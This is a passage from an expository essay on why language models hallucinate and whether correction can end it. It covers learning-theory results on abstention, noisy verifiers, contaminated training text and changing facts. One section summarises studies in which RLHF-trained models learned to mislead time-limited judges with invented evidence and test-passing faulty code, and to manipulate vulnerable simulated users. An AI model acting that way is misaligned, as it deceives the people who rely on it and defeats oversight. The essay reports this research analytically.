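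Repeated correction can also undermine the confidence level. Suppose a developer tests a model, corrects it, tests it again on a fresh sample, and releases the first version that passes. If all the versions have an error rate of 0.1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 64%. The developer can allow for this by planning the number of tests in advance and using a larger sample for each one. Reusing the old sample is worse, because the corrections may have fixed only the errors in it.

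Sampling can also provide a guarantee before training starts. Suppose the truth is one of 1,024 hypotheses and the learner receives m labelled examples at random. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than 0.1% of questions, the chance that it agrees with all m labels is less than 0.999^m. With about 10,000 labels, the chance that any such hypothesis fits them all is below 5%, so the learner can pick any hypothesis that does. Learning theorists call the result *probably approximately correct*, because there is a small chance that the sample was misleading, and even if it wasn't, the chosen hypothesis may still be wrong on up to 0.1% of questions.

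With true statements alone, there may be no sample size that offers such a guarantee. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) shows this with a learner that must choose between two models. Model A produces only claims of one type, and model B only claims of another. In one possible world, all of A's claims are true, but only a large finite selection of B's are. In the other world, the reverse is true. In both worlds, half of the training data are true claims of A's type and half are true claims of B's. If the finite selection is much larger than the square of the sample size, the sample will rarely contain the same claim twice, so the data look alike in both worlds. Whatever rule the learner uses, in at least one of these worlds it has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing a model that is almost always wrong.

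A learner that isn't restricted to a fixed set of models can avoid hallucination by repeating its training data, but then it produces nothing new. Wu and colleagues prove that it can do better if the truth set belongs to a known class with finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest group of statements for which every combination of true and false occurs in some candidate from the class. The cut-off example has a VC dimension of 1, because no candidate makes 5 true and 3 false. For a million people's birthdays, it is at least a million, since any combination of dates is possible. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension, so the theorem is of little use for the facts that models most often invent. Wu and colleagues see human feedback as one way to supply the missing assumptions about the truth.

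### Saying "I don't know"

A learner that may abstain can be reliable from its first answer. In Li, Littman and Walsh's *knows what it knows* (KWIK) framework, the learner must be right whenever it answers. It may instead say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and it is told the correct answer each time it does.

The simplest method keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all agree on a question, the learner gives their answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". In the cut-off example, once the learner has found out that statement 5 is true and statement 11 is false, only K_3, K_4 and K_5 are left. The learner can then answer every question except those about 7 and 9, and all its answers will be correct, although it doesn't yet know which of the three is true.

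For a finite class of N hypotheses, this learner abstains at most N − 1 times, because the correct answer it receives after each abstention rules out at least one hypothesis. With 1,024 hypotheses, it may abstain 1,023 times, while a learner that follows the majority makes at most ten mistakes. The difference can be even larger. If exactly one of 1,024 statements is true, a learner that answers "false" until corrected makes one mistake, while a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain until it comes across the true statement, which may take 1,023 questions.

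In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show how much a few permitted mistakes can save. Suppose one mistake is allowed. The learner follows the majority if fewer than 32 of the remaining hypotheses disagree, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention rules out at least 32 of the 1,024 hypotheses, so there can be at most 32 of them before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, and from then on the learner can afford to be completely cautious. This gives a total of at most about 64 abstentions, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces it to about 45. For N hypotheses and k permitted mistakes, their general limit is (k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1)) abstentions. The table uses this formula for two and four mistakes, and the better limits already given for none, one and ten:

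| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

The best row depends on how bad a mistake is compared with an abstention. If a mistake is as bad as 100 abstentions, allowing one mistake is best, with a worst case equivalent to about 145 abstentions. If a mistake is as bad as 10,000 abstentions, the learner should never guess.

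With infinitely many hypotheses, the number of abstentions may have no limit. If the comet in the cut-off example returns forever, a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every new return, however many past returns it has observed, because the comet might have broken up just before that return. The KWIK guarantee also depends on the truth being among the hypotheses. If it isn't, the remaining hypotheses may all give the same false prediction, and the learner will output it instead of abstaining.

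### Why models guess

Language models have no list of hypotheses to check for disagreement, and pretraining encourages them to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's explainer of the same name, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on a pretrained model's errors by comparing generation with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones.

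The sorting test consists of equal numbers of true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and plausible falsehoods picked at random. Let V be the number of true statements in the domain and E the number of plausible falsehoods. The model accepts a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E. The theorem then implies:

share of false outputs ≥ 2 × (share of sorting errors) − V/E − δ

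Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

Suppose the model accepts a share f of the falsehoods and rejects true statements that make up a share m of the text. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so together they have a probability of at least f. The model must also give rejected statements a total probability of at least m − δ. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/E, so the true ones account for at most V/E of this total, and the rejected falsehoods have a probability of at least m − V/E − δ. The model therefore produces falsehoods, accepted or rejected, with a probability of at least f + m − V/E − δ. The share of sorting errors is the average of f and m, so f + m is twice that share, which gives the inequality.

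Each birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so V/E is about 0.3%. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday claims and its miscalibration, δ, is 1%, at least 18.7% of the birthdays it produces will be false. The proof already assumes error-free training text, so cleaner text would not help. A model that always abstains escapes the limit because its δ is large.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but tests that score only accuracy discourage it, because a randomly guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries and abstaining never scores. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main tests instead of adding more tests for hallucination. If tests deducted nine points for a false answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure.

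Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly on its factual knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates from 4% to 59% for leading models.

This spread suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. But the rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, so it doesn't measure the chance that an answer is false. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest gives three false answers out of 98. One that answers 20 correctly and guesses on 5% of the rest gives four out of 24, so its answers are much more likely to be false. Even the lowest rate doesn't meet the KWIK standard, under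 which every answer comes with a guarantee of accuracy. When a model rarely guesses, its users still can't tell which answers are guesses.

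## Wrong verdicts, unchecked statements and changing facts

The argument for correction assumes that verdicts are right (premise 3) and that corrections last (premise 4). Wrong verdicts can make any learner fail, for the same reason that a single wrong label can make a hallucination detector fail. With wrong verdicts, two different truth sets can produce the same data. The learner then makes the same guesses in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

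In the cut-off example, suppose a verifier judges every statement correctly except statement 7, which it always marks true. A learner that trusts the verifier can't tell K_3 from K_4, and settles on K_4. If K_3 is the truth, the learner forever asserts that the comet returns a fourth time, and the verifier confirms the claim whenever the learner checks it.

A learner that knows how many verdicts may be wrong can avoid the falsehood by abstaining. If at most one verdict is wrong, the labels fit K_3 (with 7 wrongly marked true), K_4 (with no mistake) and K_5 (with 9 wrongly marked false), so the learner abstains only on 7 and 9. With at most m wrong verdicts, it eventually needs to abstain on at most 2m statements.

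Abstaining sacrifices far more true answers when the facts follow no pattern. Suppose a verifier has checked a million birthdays and made at most one mistake, which could be about any of them. A learner that must never assert a falsehood can't state any of the birthdays, while a learner that trusts every verdict gets at most one wrong.

Statements that nobody can check create the same difficulty. If the verifier marks 5 true and 9 false but never gives a verdict on 7, the labels again fit both K_3 and K_4. But if the verifier marks 9 true, the learner can infer that 7 is true, because every candidate that contains 9 also contains 7. A learner can therefore work out whether an unchecked statement is true if the candidates connect it to statements that people can check. Probably no such connection would reveal what Julius Caesar dreamed on a particular night, so people who rate a model's answer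 can judge only how plausible it sounds.

### Independent mistakes and shared mistakes

Random mistakes are much less harmful if the learner can have each statement checked many times. If each check is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority of 25 checks is wrong only about 0.04% of the time, or about once in 2,700 statements.

With 25 checks per statement, wrong majorities become rare but never end unless the learner keeps increasing the number of checks. Suppose that by step t it has t verdicts on each of the first t statements. The chance that a given majority is wrong is at most 0.8^t, so the chance that any of the t majorities is wrong is at most t × 0.8^t. These bounds add up to 20 over all steps, so on average at most 20 steps have a wrong majority, and with probability 1 only finitely many do. From some step on, a learner that guesses the first candidate matching all the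 majorities does as well as one with perfect labels. This requires t² verdicts by step t, or a million by step 1,000.

Premise 3 can therefore be weakened to allow some wrong verdicts, as long as the verdicts on each statement are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin.

An average accuracy of 80% doesn't guarantee this. If 25 checkers all rely on the same faulty encyclopaedia, they might all be wrong about the same 20% of statements. Their majority verdict would then be wrong about those statements too, and the vote would be unanimous. Adding checkers can even make the verdict less accurate. If 60% of checkers believe a popular misconception, one checker picked at random gets it wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 25 gets it wrong about 85% of the time.

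Repeated checks can reveal random mistakes, because two checkers who each err independently 20% of the time disagree on 32% of statements. But checkers who make the same mistakes always agree, so finding those mistakes takes a different source of evidence, such as the original birth records instead of the encyclopaedia.

### False examples in the training text

A learner that reads only supposedly true statements faces a similar problem if some of them are false. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025) lets the adversary insert any finite number of falsehoods into the positive data without telling the learner how many there are or where they are. Identification can fail after a single insertion, since K_3 with a false 7 added looks exactly like K_4.

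Generation is more robust. Raman and Raman prove that it remains possible for every countable class of infinite candidates. One of their methods relies on the falsehoods eventually running out. At each step, the learner ignores the older half of the distinct examples it has read, and from some step on the newer half contains only truths. For a countable class, some learner needs only a certain number of distinct truths to generate correctly, whichever ones they are, so the newer half eventually provides enough.

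For a finite class, a learner needs only slightly more data when some examples are false. Suppose there are q candidates and at most n false examples. The learner discards a candidate only when more than n of the statements read are missing from it. The remaining candidates together lack at most nq of these statements, so they all contain the rest. If the largest finite overlap between candidates contains d statements, nq + d + 1 distinct examples are enough. For the earlier pair of candidates with 1,000 statements in common, five false examples raise this number from 1,001 to 1,011. Butoi and Cotterell find the same small increase for several families of formal languages.

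Raman and Raman's learner doesn't need to know n, but a developer does to work out when the errors have stopped. They also prove that a fixed number of examples can be enough for every amount of noise only if all the candidates share infinitely many statements. The learner could then succeed without reading anything, as in the cut-off example.

With infinitely many candidates, one false example can make it impossible to guarantee that a learner will stop making errors by a known time. Raman and Raman show this with a construction from prime numbers, which amounts to having infinitely many topics, each with infinitely many statements. Everything about one topic is false, and everything about the others is true. If all the examples the learner sees are true, one is enough, because the learner then knows that the rest of that topic is true. If one example may be false, the adversary can present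 one statement from each of a million topics, and any of those topics might be the false one, so no fixed number of examples is enough. The learner can still eventually stop making errors by choosing a statement from topic t at step t. It then errs only once, but nobody knows when.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that only the first false example can rule out a guarantee of this kind. If some learner can meet a fixed deadline despite one false example, some learner can also meet one despite any known finite number, although the deadline may be later. The same holds when the deadline may depend on the truth set but not on the order of the data.

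### When one false example destroys generation

For some classes, a single false example can keep a learner from ever ceasing to make errors. Bai and colleagues prove this with a class that extends the earlier example of lists A and B. In that example, either everything on list A is true or everything on list B is true from some point on, and no learner can succeed without asking questions. Their class adds one signal statement, which is true only in the second case. A learner can then produce statements from list A until it reads the signal, and later and later statements from list B after that.

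If the adversary may insert one falsehood, it can present the signal in both cases. The signal then carries no information, and the learner cannot succeed, as in the earlier example. If the adversary may instead leave out one true statement, it can withhold the signal in both cases, with the same result.

Using several signals lets a learner tolerate more false examples. If four signals are all true or all false together, a learner that waits for all four can tolerate three false examples but not four. Bai and colleagues use this construction to show that for every number i, there is a class on which learners can tolerate i false examples but not i + 1. Even infinitely many signals are not enough if the learner isn't told how many examples may be false, because it then can't determine how many signals to wait for.

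This can happen only with uncountable classes, because Raman and Raman's theorem covers all countable ones. So if the truth is on a numbered list, a few false sentences in the training text won't stop a model from eventually becoming truthful.

### Endless false examples

Real text contains many false sentences, and new ones keep appearing. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, allow infinitely many false examples and also let the adversary leave out truths. They prove that generation is still possible for every countable class if the share of false examples tends to zero.

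The learner tests each candidate by the share of examples it leaves out. A correct candidate can fail a test because many of the false examples may have come early, so the learner moves failed candidates down its list instead of discarding them. The truth set fails only finitely many tests and eventually stops moving, while candidates that leave out too many examples keep moving down.

If the share of falsehoods stays at a fixed level, however small, generation fails even for some finite classes. Suppose there are 100 candidates, each of which leaves out the numbers with one pair of final digits, and the stream is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whichever candidate is the truth, 1% of the examples are false. Any number the learner outputs is false under one of the candidates, so under at least one of them it never stops making errors. By using each pair of final digits equally often, it can keep its error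 rate at 1%, the same as the stream's, but it can't guarantee a lower rate.

False examples can also force a truthful learner to say very little. Suppose that either all numbers are true or only the perfect squares are. The adversary presents mostly squares and adds the other numbers one at a time, ever more rarely. The stream is complete and correct if all numbers are true, and its share of falsehoods tends to zero if only the squares are true. A learner that eventually stops making errors in both cases must end up outputting only squares, which are a vanishing share of all the numbers. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that a learner can lose breadth in this way even when false examples are extremely rare, though not when there are only finitely many.

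Breadth becomes possible again if the text presents easy truths before hard ones. Suppose the n-th distinct example always comes from the first 10n truths. If all numbers were true, the text could not consist almost entirely of squares, because the n-th square soon exceeds 10n. The learner can therefore tell this case from one in which only the squares are true.

Some false examples may come from the model itself, since its output can end up on the web and in later training data. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lets the adversary present either a truth or anything the learner has already output. Ignoring every example that matches an earlier output doesn't fully solve the problem, because the adversary can withhold a truth until the learner has produced it. The paper shows that generation remains possible for every countable class, and that guarantees of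 success after a fixed number of examples are unchanged. For some countable classes, however, allowing the learner's outputs as examples makes the number of examples it needs depend on their order.

### Facts that change

All these results assume that the truth set stays the same. But many statements change between true and false, such as "the comet is visible tonight" or a claim about who is prime minister. If the changes never end, there is no fixed truth set for a learner to settle on. Premise 4 then causes errors, because a correction that sticks becomes wrong when the fact changes.

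Adding a date to each statement makes the truth set fixed again. If the comet was visible on 5 December 2026, that will always be true. But a statement about today is then always new, so the learner has to use earlier statements to predict whether it is true. It can do this well if the changes follow a rule it can identify, as with a comet that returns every six years.

Many changes, such as resignations, follow no known rule. A learner tracking who holds an office can repeat the latest report until a new one arrives. If the office changes hands only finitely often and news is never more than a few days late, this learner makes finitely many errors. If the changes never end, the learner keeps making errors, but their rate can be low. For example, if the office changes hands every 1,000 days on average and the news takes two days to arrive, the learner is wrong on about 0.2% of days. A limit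 on the error rate, like those Panigrahi and colleagues study for a fixed truth set, is therefore a more realistic aim than eventually making no more errors.

Even this aim is harder to meet when verdicts contain random mistakes. If the truth is fixed, the learner can overcome these mistakes by taking the majority of an ever-growing number of checks. Suppose each check is wrong 20% of the time and a statement becomes false after 1,000 checks. The majority of all checks will keep supporting the old answer for about 1,000 more. A learner that counts only the latest 25 checks changes its answer after about 13, but it is wrong about 0.04% of the time even when nothing changes. Counting more checks makes such errors rarer but delays the response to real changes.

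A large body of old text can outweigh newer reports, just as a majority of all past checks can outweigh recent ones. Thousands of articles may name the previous prime minister when only a few name the new one, so a model that follows the most common claim will be out of date. Dates on the articles help only if the model uses them to give recent reports more weight.

### Training on human approval

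So far the verifier's mistakes have not depended on what the learner does. But a model trained to win people's approval can learn to produce the kinds of answers they misjudge.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with two models of about seven billion parameters, small by current standards. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues then compared these judgements with more reliable ones, from readers without a time limit and from an average of 34 tests per program.

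The question-answering model's rewards came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each program, because a pilot study had found that people relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
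|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval mostly went to wrong answers. With the first kind of reward, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read.

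In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. If they had the same error rate on each question, adding more judges would have made the majority verdict worse. The experiment shows that developers can't assume an error rate measured before training will still hold afterwards. It doesn't show how judges with more time would have done, or how strong the effect is in today's larger models.

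A low average error rate may not be enough protection either. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users could be manipulated, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Real users may behave differently, but the result fits the distinction between random and shared mistakes. A model can learn to exploit mistakes that depend on something it can recognise, but not random ones.

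### Retraining on approved output

Developers can also let a model produce its own training data, keep only what a verifier approves, and repeat. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether this process leads to the truth. They study it mathematically in linear regression, where the model estimates unknown numbers from noisy measurements. The verifier has its own estimate of those numbers and approves any data point close enough to what that estimate predicts.

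They prove that if the amount of approved data keeps growing, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, even if the verifier's range of acceptable values includes the truth. Suppose the true value is 10, and the verifier approves anything from 8 to 14, a range centred on its estimate of 11. A model centred on the truth produces values on both sides of 10, and the verifier rejects more of the low ones. The average of the approved values is therefore above 10, and retraining moves the model upwards. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up.

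The process can still help at first. If the model starts at 7 and each round halves its distance from 11, its first five values are 7, 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then grows towards 1. A developer who looked only at the first two rounds would conclude that the process was leading to the truth.

Three experiments support different parts of this account. In simulated regression with a biased verifier, 60 rounds of retraining brought the model to the verifier's estimate rather than the truth. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator's best score for distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.17, against 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped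 early or reversed. In the third experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and retraining on the best 12.5% improved them for several rounds before levelling off.

The image experiment measured how realistic the images looked, and the summary experiment measured how many words a summary shared with a reference text. Neither tested whether a model comes to believe a verifier's falsehoods, so the only evidence that it converges on the verifier's beliefs is the theorem and the simulation. In both, the model stops using real data after the first round, so fresh measurements could still correct the model's errors.

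Automatic fact-checkers can provide a reward that tracks the truth more closely than a rater's impression does. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for the share of its claims that passed an automatic check made its answers less detailed or less relevant. The theory of generation allows the same retreat into safe statements. When they also rewarded detail and relevance, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and the answers became 23% more detailed. This is strong evidence that feedback can reduce errors without sacrificing breadth. It doesn't show that the remaining errors will end, and an automatic fact-checker can't reveal falsehoods in its own sources.

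### Correcting one fact after another

Developers can also try to correct a model by changing the parameters that seem to store a particular fact. Premise 4 requires such an edit to survive later edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues made many edits in sequence with two methods, ROME and MEMIT. The models gradually forgot the facts from earlier edits and became worse at other tasks, and after enough edits their performance abruptly collapsed.

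In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that even single edits worked less well than earlier tests had suggested. Those tests fed the model the correct words of the answer as it generated each next word, so a wrong word could not affect the ones after it. When the model had to produce the whole answer by itself, edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with more than 95% in earlier reports. The editing methods failed badly with 1,000 edits in sequence.

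These results concern particular editing methods, so they don't rule out lasting corrections. Better methods may preserve more edits. A developer can also keep every correction in a database that the model consults, or add them all to the data for the next round of training. The learners in Gold's game can similarly consult everything they have read. But somebody has to update the database when facts change.

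### Learning when no feedback is perfect

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020), a research agenda for AI alignment, starts from the assumption that any piece of feedback may be wrong. One of Demski's examples is language, where people learn to use words correctly although no speaker is a perfect authority on their use.

Demski wants a learner to form hypotheses about what feedback means and to reinterpret old feedback when those hypotheses change. The standard it uses to judge them may also be wrong, so people should be able to give feedback on that standard, on the standard for judging standards, and so on. No single level is perfect, but Demski expects each additional level to help somewhat. Because nobody could teach infinitely many levels separately, the learner has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. People should also be able to correct how the learner reaches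 its answers, including how it responds to corrections.

In the cut-off example, this could help a learner that has wrongly settled on K_4. Somebody might point out that the astronomers who reported the fourth return often confuse this comet with another. The learner could then distrust their verdict on statement 7 and look for other evidence. A learner that treats every verdict as final can't use this information.

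But the argument at the start of this section still applies. If K_3 and K_4 would lead people to give the same feedback at every level, including comments on each other's reliability, no learner can be right in both cases. Extra levels help only if somebody at some level has evidence that distinguishes the two. Demski's proposal lets a learner use such evidence but doesn't guarantee that it exists.

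Sharing lessons between levels also carries a risk. If the learner applies one mistaken assumption at every level, the levels will agree because they share the same error, like checkers who use the same faulty encyclopaedia.

A learner that is free to reinterpret feedback can also dismiss correct feedback. If it believes K_4 and reads that statement 7 is false, it could decide that the verdict is a mistake and keep its belief. If it can do this without limit, no verdict can force it to give up K_4. To prevent this, a designer has to limit how readily the learner explains verdicts away, for example by assuming that at most a certain share of them are wrong. The designer may be mistaken about that share, and under Demski's proposal the assumption would also be open to correction.
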